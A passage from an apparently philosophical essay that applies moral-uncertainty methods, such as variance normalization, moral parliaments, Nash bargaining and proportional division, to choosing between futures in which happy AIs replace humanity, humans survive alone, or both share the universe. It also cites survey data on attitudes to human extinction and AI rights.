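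| Weight of the Suffering world | Successor passes Human-only | Shared passes Human-only | Successor passes Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.2% | 84.9% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 95.3% | 67.3% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 70.4% | 19.3% | 99.5% |
| 1 in a million | 51.7% | 9.8% | 99.0% |

Giving the Suffering world a small weight solves the problem only if the weight is very small. When that world is rare, it adds roughly its weight times the square of its score to the variance. A weight of one in 40,000 is enough to double the impartial variance. If the world were ten times as bad, a weight a hundred times smaller would have the same effect.

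Some other measures of spread are less sensitive to this. If we equalized the average distance from the median, without squaring it, a weight of one in 10,000 on the Suffering world would put the first threshold at 52% instead of 70%. Range normalization is more sensitive and puts the threshold at 98% however small the Suffering world's weight is, as long as that world is on the list.

There may also be no limit to how bad things can get because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, we could seemingly always make a dystopia twice as bad by making it much bigger or its suffering more intense. If each dystopia in an endless series is twice as bad as the last and a quarter as likely, each adds the same amount to the variance, so the variance is infinite and we can't divide by it. MacAskill and colleagues think many theories without limits can still be normalized, but only if the weights of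 extreme outcomes shrink quickly enough.

### Which options should count?

So far, we have assumed that the five worlds are the only options. A narrow method normalizes theories over the options in a particular decision. A broad method normalizes them across all the decisions a person might face, so the exchange rate between theories stays the same from one decision to the next.

Narrow methods behave strangely when there are only two options, because they always place the better option one standard deviation above the mean and the worse option one below, however close together the two are. Suppose someone has 60% credence in the impartial view and 40% in the indifferent loyalist view. Given all five worlds, she would choose the Shared world. But if only the Shared and Successor worlds are available, the narrow method gives the impartial view's one-point preference the same weight as the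 loyalist view's 90-point preference, so she chooses the Successor world. Removing the other three worlds lowers the credence in the impartial view needed to choose the Successor world over the Shared world from 99% to 50%.

When only two worlds are compared, every narrow method favours the one with more credence behind it. Narrow methods can therefore produce the same cyclic rankings as My Favourite Option, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove.

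They prefer the broad version partly for this reason and partly because it allows for decisions that matter more on some theories than on others. For example, whether to tell a small lie may matter a great deal to a Kantian and hardly at all to a utilitarian. A narrow method would give both views the same spread in that decision, whereas a broad method only requires their spreads to match over all decisions taken together.

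In *Moral Uncertainty*, by contrast, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version, as they do for the Borda rule, partly because it is easier to use. In their paper with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord answer that they are trying to say which choice is correct, and that how to make that choice in practice is a separate question.

### A prior over cosmic futures

The broad version requires a weight for each possible option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using a person's fundamental prior, which is how likely she would consider each option before she had any evidence. If she used her current beliefs instead, the exchange rate would change whenever she learned something about the world. She might then make a choice knowing she would soon wish she had chosen differently.

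This prior is hard to specify for cosmic futures. We could start with Moorhouse and MacAskill's view that the vast majority of ways to use resources have essentially no value, and put nearly all the weight on the Empty world. That alone changes little, because the Successor world still passes the Human-only world at about 51% if the Suffering world's impartial score is again −100 and the other four worlds share the remaining weight equally.

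The relative weights of those four worlds matter much more. The threshold rises to 86% if the Successor world is a hundred times as likely as each of the other three, and falls to 15% if the Human-only world is. So if happy AIs seem easy to create, the view that values them has less influence. The threshold for passing the Shared world changes much less, from 99.8% in the first case to 94% in the second.

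A prior from before any evidence also seems unlikely to give humans much weight, because it would presumably cover an enormous number of possible species. If the Successor world were a million times as likely as each of the three worlds that contain humans, it would rank above the Human-only world only if p were above 99.8%. But it seems bizarre that humanity's improbability before we knew that humans existed should make loyalty to humanity count for so much more.

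Small weights also weaken the protection against extreme theories. If the Successor world had a weight of one in a million, a near-absolute loyalist could place it 1,000 standard deviations below the mean. Even a 0.1% credence in that view would then contribute about one standard deviation, similar to what a more ordinary view contributes with nearly all the credence.

Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't avoid these problems, because we still have to decide what counts as one possibility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, philosophers also disagree about whether a lack of evidence justifies equal probabilities. Some think we should use a set of probability distributions instead of one. If the set included both hundredfold cases, the threshold for passing the Human-only world could be 15% or 86%. On some permissive views, someone with p at 50% could then choose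 either world.

The entry also discusses possibilities that have never occurred to us. Neolithic people could hardly have assigned probabilities to the things we worry about now, and we may be in much the same position when we think about civilizations spread across billions of galaxies.

Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* discusses giving weights to plans instead of outcomes. We could weight all plans equally or give simpler plans more weight, but he points out that irrelevant details can then change the variance. Suppose two plans lead to worlds worth 0 and 100, so their standard deviation is 50. Now suppose a memo will arrive in red or blue ink, with equal probability, and a plan can make a different choice for each colour. There are now four plans, with expected values of 0, 50, 50 and 100, and the standard deviation falls to about 35. If the memo arrives only in decisions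 that matter on one view, this irrelevant detail gives that view more influence.

The range is still 100. Armstrong counts this in favour of range normalization, but he finds it hard to see why the worst possible outcome should matter so much. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2019) raises a related worry about the Borda rule, for which MacAskill and colleagues use the same kind of weighting. He doubts that there is a natural way to define the weights without making the result depend on irrelevant facts.

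### Plans that are worse on every view

Gustafsson's objection to My Favourite Theory also applies to variance normalization in its narrow form. In the earlier example, someone evenly split between the impartial and indifferent loyalist views was about to read an argument that would leave her 70% confident in one of them. If she can choose from all five worlds, variance normalization avoids the problem, because she chooses the Shared world whichever view she ends up favouring. But suppose that after she reads the argument, a fair coin flip determines whether her options are the Successor and Shared worlds or the Human-only and Shared worlds.

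With only two options, narrow variance normalization always follows the view she finds more likely. If the argument favours the impartial view, she chooses the Successor world when it is available and the Shared world otherwise. If it favours the loyalist view, she chooses the Human-only world when it is available and the Shared world otherwise.

If the impartial view is true, there is a 70% chance that the argument will favour it, in which case her choices average 99.5. If the argument favours the loyalist view instead, they average 50. Her plan therefore has an expected score of 0.7 × 99.5 + 0.3 × 50, or about 84.7. If the loyalist view is true, the same reasoning gives 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 45, or 80. Always taking the Shared world would score 99 on the impartial view and 90 on the loyalist view, so she can see that her plan is worse whichever view is true.

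She could try to avoid this by normalizing over all the complete plans available at the start. Gustafsson objects that her choice would then depend on options she can no longer reach. For example, once the coin has ruled out the Human-only world, it is hard to see why that world should affect how she compares the other two.

A broad method avoids the problem if its exchange rate never changes. If we fix the rate using the five equally weighted worlds, she chooses the Shared world in all four situations. Hänni and Popper (2023) make a more general case for a fixed rate in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, using a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. They argue that any rational method must be equivalent to giving each theory a weight and maximizing the weighted sum, and they extend the argument to people who learn between choices.

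This supports a fixed rate, but it doesn't show that equal variance is the right way to set it. Gustafsson also finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do today depends on her past priors. The broad method needs something that doesn't change as she learns, but a fixed prior could be just as arbitrary as a fixed exchange rate.

### What if the stakes really are higher?

The most basic objection to equal say is that some theories may really imply that more is at stake. A theory, unlike a person whose concerns we ignore, can't be treated unfairly. If one view implies that a decision is enormously important and another that it hardly matters, giving them equal influence seems to misrepresent both.

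Baker compares Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor with Dudeism, a religion that is inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski* and mainly teaches people to take it easy. Someone evenly split between them should presumably spend much more of her time and money helping people than bowling. But normalization gives the two views equal influence.

MacAskill and colleagues raise a similar problem with the example of Meursault, who gradually becomes a nihilist. He first stops believing that art has value, then that other people's welfare does, and finally that his own happiness does. It seems natural to say that he thinks less is at stake at each step. But if every theory must have the same spread, his remaining values become more important each time he gives one up, until he gives up the last one and all that importance suddenly disappears.

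Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that normalization can have different purposes. It could describe how theories really compare, though the researchers disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say is relevant to that. It could be a deliberate departure from the true comparison, to stop a very unlikely theory with enormous stakes from dominating. Or it could provide a common scale for theories that have no true comparison.

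MacAskill and colleagues recommend giving theories the same spread only when there is no fact about how the theories compare. In that case, neither theory can have higher stakes than the other, so the objection that equal spread ignores higher stakes doesn't arise. They don't normalize comparable theories separately. Suppose two impartial views agree about the value of human welfare, but one gives AI welfare full weight and the other gives it half weight. We should keep these views on their shared scale and normalize them as a group against any theory that can't be compared with them. The view with more at stake then keeps its greater influence within the group.

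The impartial and loyalist views may be comparable by their content. Tarsney argues in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that we should compare theories using their content, including the claims that explain their verdicts, and not only the values they give to options. If both views value human welfare for the same reasons, comparing them this way leads back to the human-world scale, adjusted for the extra value the loyalist places on survival. The choice between the Successor and Human-only worlds would then no longer depend on how bad the Suffering world is.

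## What would a moral parliament choose?

Variance normalization gives theories equal influence by rescaling their scores, whereas a moral parliament does it by giving them seats. We imagine an assembly in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, let the delegates bargain and vote, and do what they decide. We don't have to say how many loyalist points an impartial point is worth, because delegates can make a deal without comparing how much each side gains, just as two people can.

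### From a metaphor to a voting rule

Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. He first described it publicly in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (Bostrom 2009), where he called it a kind of metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right. His example was someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates get their way on most issues, but the utilitarian delegates care enormously about a few and will give up influence elsewhere to win on those. So the person might donate part of his income to research on threats to humanity's future and otherwise live selfishly.

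An ordinary majority vote wouldn't produce this result, because delegates with 90% of the seats have no reason to bargain. Bostrom's remedy is proportional chances voting, which Newberry and Ord later worked into a fuller proposal. After bargaining, each delegate votes for one option, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Ten delegates out of a hundred then have bargaining power, because they control a 10% chance of an outcome the others may dread. They can trade votes on one issue for votes on another, or propose a compromise as a new option.

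Taken literally, this method would sometimes make a person do something she is 99% sure is terrible, just because of an unlucky draw. Bostrom and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice that there is no lottery, but we can stipulate that the imaginary delegates never do.

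Newberry and Ord illustrate the method with Kira, who is ordering dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie, 30% in a view that counts pigs but not clams, which favours linguine with clams, and 10% in a view that counts all animals, which favours lentil curry. Her remaining 20% is in a rule against eating pork, which allows either of the other dishes. My Favourite Theory picks the pie and My Favourite Option picks the linguine. Newberry and Ord think a parliament would probably pick the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. They have to guess how the bargaining would go because the example doesn't include scores. We have scores for the five worlds, so we can check what the delegates would accept.

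### The Shared world as a deal

Suppose the parliament contains only impartial delegates and indifferent loyalists. If they can't agree, the impartial delegates vote for the Successor world and the loyalists for the Human-only world, so the Successor world wins with probability p. On the impartial view, this lottery is worth 100p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 99p. The Shared world is worth 99, so the impartial delegates prefer it to the lottery if p is below about 99%. On the loyalist view, the lottery is worth 100(1 − p) and the Shared world is worth 90, so the loyalists prefer the Shared world if p is above 10%.

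Both sides therefore prefer a guaranteed Shared world to the lottery when p is between 10% and 99%. At p = 50%, the lottery is worth about 50 points to each side, while the Shared world is worth 99 to one and 90 to the other. The lower limit is 12.5% with mild loyalists and 8.3% with hostile ones, because loyalists who dread the Successor world more are more willing to compromise to avoid it.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, propose a very similar compromise. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to digital minds that are far better than humans at turning resources into welfare, and giving 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second. They think it may also be at least 90% as good as the first from an ordinary human perspective, because digital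 minds would make the world so rich that even 0.01% would be far more than people have now. They therefore think it makes sense to accept a lower chance of either extreme in return for a higher chance of the compromise.

Their human share is 0.01%, 200 times smaller than the 2% used for the table of scores. With that share, the impartial delegates would accept the deal unless p was above about 99.99%. Humans would still get two million galaxies if the reachable universe has 20 billion. The 90% is easier to dispute. It seems reasonable, perhaps even too low, for someone who wants people to live long and prosperous lives. But a loyalist who wants humans to run the future might not be satisfied with one part in ten thousand of it, however many galaxies that is. If she scored the Shared world at 50, she would choose it over the lottery only if p was above 50%.

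Even when both sides would accept the Shared world, they might agree on something else. Suppose p is 20%, so the loyalists have 80 of the 100 seats. They could offer to have ten of their delegates vote for the Shared world if all 20 impartial delegates do the same. The impartial delegates would think this deal gave them a 30% chance of the Shared world, and they would value it at 30.4 points, compared with 20.8 without a deal. The loyalists would expect 97 points instead of 80. Both sides expect to gain, but the Human-only world wins the vote by 70 to 30. To know which deal the delegates would reach, we need a theory of bargaining.

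### What happens if the talks fail?

The standard theory comes from the mathematician John Nash. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to moral theories. They start with a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. The delegates then choose the option A with the highest value of

B(A) = (I(A) − d₁)^p × (L(A) − d₂)^(1 − p)

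where I(A) and L(A) are the option's impartial and loyalist scores, and d₁ and d₂ are the scores of the disagreement point. Lotteries between worlds count as options too, and neither side accepts less than it would get without a deal.

Suppose p is 50% and failure leads to the Empty world, which both sides score at 0. The Successor world is then worth √(100 × 0) = 0, the Human-only world √(1 × 100) = 10, and the Shared world √(99 × 90) ≈ 94. A fair coin toss between the Successor and Human-only worlds is worth about 50. Multiplying the gains favours options that leave both sides fairly happy. It also needs no exchange rate between the two sides' scores, because multiplying all of one side's scores by a thousand multiplies every option's value by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

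Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a similar example, with two extreme options and a third that each side considers 70% as good as its favourite. If each side scores the other's favourite at 0, and failing to agree would also give both sides 0, the delegates choose the third option whenever the credence in each theory is between 30% and 70%. The Shared world is a better compromise than that third option, so they choose it over a wider range of credences.

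But the range depends heavily on the disagreement point. For real negotiators, this is what would happen if they walked away. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so we have to choose the disagreement point ourselves, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no choice uniquely compelling. Their formula gives the following results for the five worlds, with the indifferent loyalist.

| If the talks fail | The delegates settle on the Shared world when p is |
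|---|---|
| Each side gets its lowest score among the Successor, Shared and Human-only worlds | 10% to 99% |
| The Empty world follows | 10% to 99% |
| A lottery follows, with each side's chance equal to its credence | 28% to 90% |
| Each side gets its lowest score among all five worlds, and the Suffering world's impartial score is −10,000 | 84% to 99.98% |
| The Human-only world follows | never |
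| The Successor world follows | never |

The range for the lottery is narrower because credence counts twice. A larger party gets a better fallback from the lottery and more bargaining power from the exponents. If we multiply the gains without the exponents, the range widens to between 18% and 98%.

In the fourth row, the impartial delegates are so afraid of the Suffering world that they will accept almost anything to avoid it, and the delegates choose the Human-only world until p reaches about 84%. Variance normalization had a similar problem, with a threshold of 85%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would probably avoid this by using the first row. They imagine Abdullah, who is choosing among several reasonable grant proposals when he also receives a request for money to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals. Nobody would fund that request, so it shouldn't affect how he chooses among the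 others. For the same reason, it seems sensible to leave out any world that is worse than some alternative on every view.

The last two rows are more troubling. If failure means a world of humans and few conscious AIs, the loyalists already have their favourite world, so they refuse every offer, even when they hold only 1% of the seats. If failure means that AI developers replace humanity anyway, the impartial delegates can refuse every offer. Real negotiators can reasonably consider what happens if talks fail, but it would be strange if the Successor world ranked higher morally because we were already heading for it.

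### Does a parliament stop fanaticism?

When we maximized expected choiceworthiness, a credence of one in 20 billion in the impartial view could be enough to rank the Successor world above the Human-only world. In a parliament, the same credence gets one seat in 20 billion. The impartial delegates don't get more seats by claiming that their cause is a trillion times more important than anyone else's. They can only concentrate their few votes on the issues they care about most.

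Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that Nash bargaining resists fanaticism but doesn't rule it out. The delegates can choose the option an unlikely theory ranks highest if failing to agree would be disastrous according to the likelier theory and only slightly bad according to the unlikely one. Suppose someone has 1% credence in the impartial view and 99% in the indifferent loyalist view, and can choose only between the Successor and Human-only worlds. Suppose also that if the talks fail, the last humans will suffer horribly, but there will be enough happy AIs to bring the impartial score up to 0. By their formula, if the loyalists score this outcome below −10,000, the delegates choose the Successor world for certain, because the loyalists are desperate for a deal even though they have nearly all the seats.

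This is an odd disagreement point, and most of the natural ones wouldn't have this effect. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also aren't sure that fanaticism is a mistake. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, but in their 2024 published version they found bargaining neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

### If the Shared world is impossible

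Suppose humans and AIs can't live in the same universe, perhaps because nobody can stop the AIs from eventually taking over everything. The delegates then have almost nothing to bargain over. Moving one percentage point of probability from the Human-only world to the Successor world gives the impartial delegates 0.99 points and takes one from the loyalists, so no change helps both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that with two options, and with each side's worse option as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is the lottery. If the delegates vote, the Successor world wins when p is above 50%, as it did with My Favourite Option.

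The delegates could trade concessions on other issues. For instance, loyalists with 40% of the seats might give way on animal welfare or foreign aid in return for the Human-only world, if the impartial delegates cared enough about those issues. But it is hard to think of another issue that would matter as much to a total utilitarian as the use of the entire reachable universe. The delegates might also agree to put off the choice in case they learn something.

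Newberry and Ord see it as an advantage of a parliament that it can choose compromises that maximizing expected choiceworthiness never would. But the delegates may reject a compromise if it is a poor one. Suppose the only possible Shared world is a miserable truce that scores 45 on both views, and p is 51%. The lottery that the delegates expect is worth 51.5 on average to the impartial delegates and 49 to the loyalists, so both sides reject the truce if they care only about average scores. We then count the votes, and the Successor world wins by 51 to 49. Believing in a lottery is supposed to protect minorities, but here it leaves the loyalists with 0, when they would gladly have accepted 45 if they had known there was no lottery.

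### From a choice to a ranking

A parliament picks a winner but doesn't rank the other options. To get a full ranking, we can remove the winner, let the delegates choose again from the rest, and repeat until no options are left.

If p is 60% and the loyalists are indifferent, the Shared world comes first, at least with the disagreement points in the first three rows of the table. Once it is removed, the Successor world beats the Human-only world by 60 votes to 40. The Human-only world comes third, since everyone prefers it to the Empty world, and the Suffering world comes last. If p is 40%, the Human-only world comes second and the Successor world third. If p is 40% and the loyalists are hostile, the Successor world falls to fourth, because the loyalists also have enough votes to put the Empty world above it. Averaging on the best-world scale would have kept it third, but when delegates choose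 between two options and have nothing to trade, the strength of their preferences doesn't affect the vote.

Even this procedure can fail when there are three parties. Suppose three views each hold a third of the seats, and the available worlds are Successor, Human-only and Empty.

| Party | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Successor | Human-only | Empty |
| Hostile loyalist | Human-only | Empty | Successor |
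| Suffering-focused | Empty | Successor | Human-only |

The suffering-focused party ranks the Successor world second because, we can suppose, designers have removed nearly all suffering from the AIs but not from humans. Two of the three parties prefer the Successor world to the Human-only world, two prefer the Human-only world to the Empty world, and two prefer the Empty world to the Successor world. The majority preferences form a cycle, as they can with My Favourite Option.

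If each party votes for its favourite, the three worlds tie, and the Successor world can finish first, second or last depending on how we break the tie. If we give first place to the Successor world, the Human-only world wins the next vote and the Empty world comes last. If we give first place to the Human-only world, the Empty world comes second and the Successor world last. If we give first place to the Empty world, the Successor world comes second and the Human-only world last.

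Adding the Shared world helps only a little. The impartial and loyalist delegates could agree to vote for it, giving it a two-thirds chance and the Empty world one-third, a lottery worth 66 to the impartial delegates. But the suffering-focused delegates like the Shared world least of the four, since it has all the human suffering plus nearly all of the AIs' suffering. They could offer to vote for the Successor world instead of the Empty world. If the loyalists went back to voting for the Human-only world, that deal would be worth 67 to the impartial delegates. The outcome depends on who makes the last offer. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a consensus policy should include strong safeguards against creating misery, even at some cost to humans. Such safeguards might win over the suffering-focused delegates, but only if they left very little misery in the Shared world.

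Newberry and Ord accept that these cycles are a major theoretical defect, but think they are almost unavoidable for any method that avoids fanaticism. They cite work by the philosopher Nick Beckstead showing that any way of handling uncertainty must let tiny probabilities of huge stakes dominate decisions, be too timid about them, or allow cyclic preferences. Another difficulty is that real parliaments use many different rules and political theorists haven't agreed on the best ones, so we might have to work out the ideal form of government before we could specify the ideal moral parliament.

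### Dividing resources instead of votes

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) describes a thought experiment called *Torn Up*, in which Jane wants to give away her fortune. According to one moral theory, she should fund deworming pills for children abroad, and according to another, she should fund local soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would usually mean giving all of it to one cause.

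Kaczmarek and colleagues propose treating theories as owners of property. Each theory's representative gets a share of a person's resources equal to that person's credence in the theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like and make deals only when both sides benefit. In another of their examples, Jane's credence is split evenly between total utilitarianism, which favours a charity that helps people have children, and anti-natalism, which favours one that provides contraception. If each representative spends half the money on its favourite, the effects cancel out. Both would rather spend everything on bed nets against malaria, so they agree to do that. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash solution to choose among possible deals, with the proportional split as the disagreement point. They don't need credences as exponents, because the credences already determine the shares.

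If we divide the reachable universe in this way, someone with p at 50% gives ten billion galaxies to each side. The impartial representative fills its galaxies with happy AIs, and the loyalist representative uses its own for humans. The result is a kind of Shared world, as it is at any p between 0 and 100%. Even 1% credence in the loyalist view gives humanity 200 million galaxies, a hundred times as many as Shulman and Bostrom's policy would. With divisible resources, the Successor world comes first only if the person is certain of the impartial view.

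This seems generous to humans, who might have no use for most of those galaxies. Suppose the loyalist representative needs only 2% of the universe and doesn't care what happens to the other 48%. The impartial representative would love to have it but may have nothing to offer in return. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which George is unsure whether he must give his savings to charity or may buy his dream car. They conclude that when a representative doesn't care how its share is spent, either use is appropriate. This sensibly keeps morality from being too demanding for George. But applied to the universe, it would make leaving 9.6 billion galaxies empty just as appropriate as filling them with happy AIs. Dominance would favour giving them to the AIs, because one view strongly prefers this and the other has no objection.

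Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a different worry about splitting. In their example, James is dividing a budget between poverty and animal welfare. If each theory's score rises linearly with the money it gets, then under Nash bargaining a split is no better than a weighted coin toss for the whole budget. Most people who want to split their donations wouldn't be happy with the coin toss. The problem is smaller for the five worlds because a loyalist's score doesn't rise linearly. The first few galaxies matter far more to her than the last few billion, so she would much rather have a small guaranteed share than a chance of everything.

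Some options can't be divided, though. If the Shared world is impossible, we can't choose half of a Human-only world instead. For such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the person's credence in it, and let the theories' representatives bargain before the draw. One version of their theory chooses the option that wins the draw, and another chooses the option most likely to win. They leave open which version is better. In a case where the draw would give a 10% chance of pushing a man in front of a trolley, one of the three finds randomizing plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. If only the Successor and Human-only worlds are available, the first version gives the Successor world a chance of p, and the second chooses it if p is above 50%.

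People could also divide the future among themselves. John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, argues that giving everyone a say would create "a real life moral parliament", which hedges against a mistaken moral theory controlling everything. A view's share of seats would then depend on how many people held it, which could be very different from how likely any one person thought it was to be true.

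### A parliament in software

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users apply these methods to a charity budget. The user chooses worldviews and assigns delegates to each. The tool describes a worldview by how much it values different beneficiaries, present and future people, creating good and preventing harm, and things like pleasure and justice, and by its attitude to risk. It describes each of 19 hypothetical projects by the kinds of benefit it produces, the size of those benefits and its chance of success. The tool uses these descriptions to score each project on each worldview, then applies the method the user picks.

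Rethink Priorities used survey answers about members' moral views to model the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. About two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. With the same delegates and projects, the results varied dramatically with the method used to reach a decision. My Favourite Theory favoured projects to reduce global catastrophic risks, while maximizing expected choiceworthiness split the money between shrimp welfare and AI risk. Nash bargaining and proportional division spread the money most widely.

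The tool also shows that bargaining can be sensitive to stakes. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, Rethink Priorities made one project, a fund to warn the public about existential threats, ten times as beneficial. Nash bargaining and maximizing expected choiceworthiness then favoured the project, but approval voting still didn't. This is consistent with what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten doesn't change the bargain, but multiplying one project's score changes how that project compares with the others on the same theory.

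These results are about charity budgets, so they don't show where the Successor world ranks. A worldview in the tool can give weight to humans and none to other beings, but the tool has no obvious place for someone who wants humanity to continue for its own sake. Rethink Priorities also found it hard to agree on the numbers, even for a tool meant mainly for teaching.

### Keeping the deal

A parliament may choose differently when it splits a decision into parts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. The utilitarian delegates care mostly about where the money goes, and the common-sense delegates care mostly about the killing. If they consider both choices together,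 they can agree to let the two die and fund work on extinction risk, which scores 9 out of 10 on both theories. If they consider each choice separately, they have nothing to trade, and under Nash bargaining, Jenny tosses a coin each time. On average, the two coin tosses score 0 on both theories.

Something similar could happen with the Shared world. Suppose p is 60%. The loyalists agree to create a vast number of AIs on the condition that humans keep their place. A century later, the AIs exist and someone proposes that humanity should gently dwindle. If the parliament treats this as a new question, it chooses only between the Shared and Successor worlds, and the Successor world wins by 60 votes to 40. The loyalists lose what they were promised. If they had expected this, they would not have agreed to create the AIs.

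One solution is a single session that settles every choice a person will ever make, but Newberry and Ord think this would be far too complicated to be useful. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that the delegates should consider whatever plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can decide on both of her choices at once, so she gets the better result. But nobody alive today can decide how people will treat a deal in a hundred years, let alone a billion. By this rule, today's parliament might have to consider only whether to create the AIs, without being able to settle what happens afterwards.

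Shulman and Bostrom also think the deal would be hard to keep. The utilitarian case for giving digital minds everything would remain after they exist, and even ordinary political principles could lead in that direction. If digital minds had votes, they could soon outvote humans on taxes and property. If they had an equal claim to a basic income, the money that kept a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

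Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some restrictions on digital minds might be fair, because we would accept them for humans in the same position. For example, if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably limit how many they could have. They also consider creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect humanity's share. That might make the deal last, and the minds would approve of it. But they worry that there may be something wrong with designing people to agree with us, just as there might be with engineering children's genes to make them obedient to their parents.

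## Which weightings are reasonable?

All of these methods need a value for p, and MacAskill and colleagues don't supply one. They argue that everyone should be at least reasonably unsure about morality, but they leave open how much credence each theory deserves and whether a person should use the credences she actually has or the ones she ought to have. If only actual credences matter, someone who has never thought about AI welfare can set p at zero. We can call a value of p unreasonable only if people can be wrong about p.

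She may not need to be very precise about p. On the best-world scale, the Shared world comes first at most values of p. But the order of the Successor and Human-only worlds still depends on p, and on the human-world scale, which world comes first also depends on p.

### What surveys can tell us

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers whether they favoured consequentialism, deontology or virtue ethics, which are roughly the views that morality is about outcomes, duties or character. We can't work out p from their answers, because philosophers who favour the same view could rank the five worlds differently. A consequentialist might be an average utilitarian, or might count humanity's survival as a good outcome in itself. A deontologist might agree with the total utilitarian about the five worlds, because a gentle decline violates nobody's rights. A virtue ethicist could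 see loyalty to humanity as a virtue or as a vice.

Surveys of the public address the subject more directly. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. They also asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, which is close to the main claim of total utilitarianism. The average answer was 4.45, where 1 meant definitely not, 4 was the midpoint and 7 meant definitely.

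Their main experiments used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people rank these in that order, from best to worst. The question is whether the gap between no deaths and 80% is bigger than the gap between 80% and 100%. If the victims matter most, the first gap should be bigger, because it contains four times as many deaths. Parfit thought the second was bigger, because extinction leaves no chance of recovery and no future.

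Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States this question, in five versions. The table shows the share who thought the second gap was bigger, among those who ranked the outcomes in the obvious order.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
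| Standard, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The version without deaths most resembles a gentle decline. In Britain it doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that the deaths in the other versions distracted people from the loss of the future. The increase in America was smaller and not statistically significant.

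The last row shows that most people care a great deal about a good future once someone describes it to them, but it doesn't show whose future they care about. The researchers told this group that after extinction no humans would ever live again and that all human knowledge and culture would be lost. In effect, people were comparing a flourishing human world with the Empty world, which an impartial utilitarian and a loyalist would both find terrible. A version in which happy AIs inherit the knowledge and culture would separate the two views. If the share then fell from 77% to 20%, most people had probably been objecting to the loss of happiness and achievement, and if it stayed at 77%, to the loss of humans.

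Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked two groups of Americans (185 and 251 people) and one group of 143 people in China about humans going extinct within 100 years. In each group, between 66% and 70% called this bad, fewer than 10% called it good, and the rest said neither. Most had imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. They thought painless extinction would be less bad, but on average still bad. One of their most strongly endorsed reasons for thinking extinction bad was the loss of all human progress. That reason might not apply to the Successor world if the AIs preserved that progress and built on it.

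*Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports the latest results from the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that has asked Americans the same questions since 2021. Only 37% thought that AIs belong in humanity's "moral circle", and 85% wanted sentient AIs to be subservient to humans. The impartial view requires including sentient AIs in the moral circle, but more than 37% of Americans may hold it. Almost 70% said that most people who are important to them think AIs can't have feelings. Some of those who left AIs out of the circle may think so too, and they might answer differently about AIs they knew to be conscious.

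Experts also disagree about the facts. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey of 67 specialists in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. Their median estimate was a 90% chance that conscious computer systems are possible in principle, but they disagreed about whether such systems' lives will be good or bad overall. This disagreement matters for anyone trying to bring about a Successor world, but it doesn't affect p.

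Blue Rose Research polled just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. Humans survive in these futures, so the answers are more relevant to the Shared world than to the Successor world. They suggest that many people would give a Shared world run by AIs less than the 90 points it gets in the loyalist columns. If the indifferent loyalist gives it 50, the Shared world overtakes the Human-only world on the best-world scale only when p is above 34%, instead of 9%. This barely helps the Successor world, which still needs a p of about 98% to pass the Shared world.

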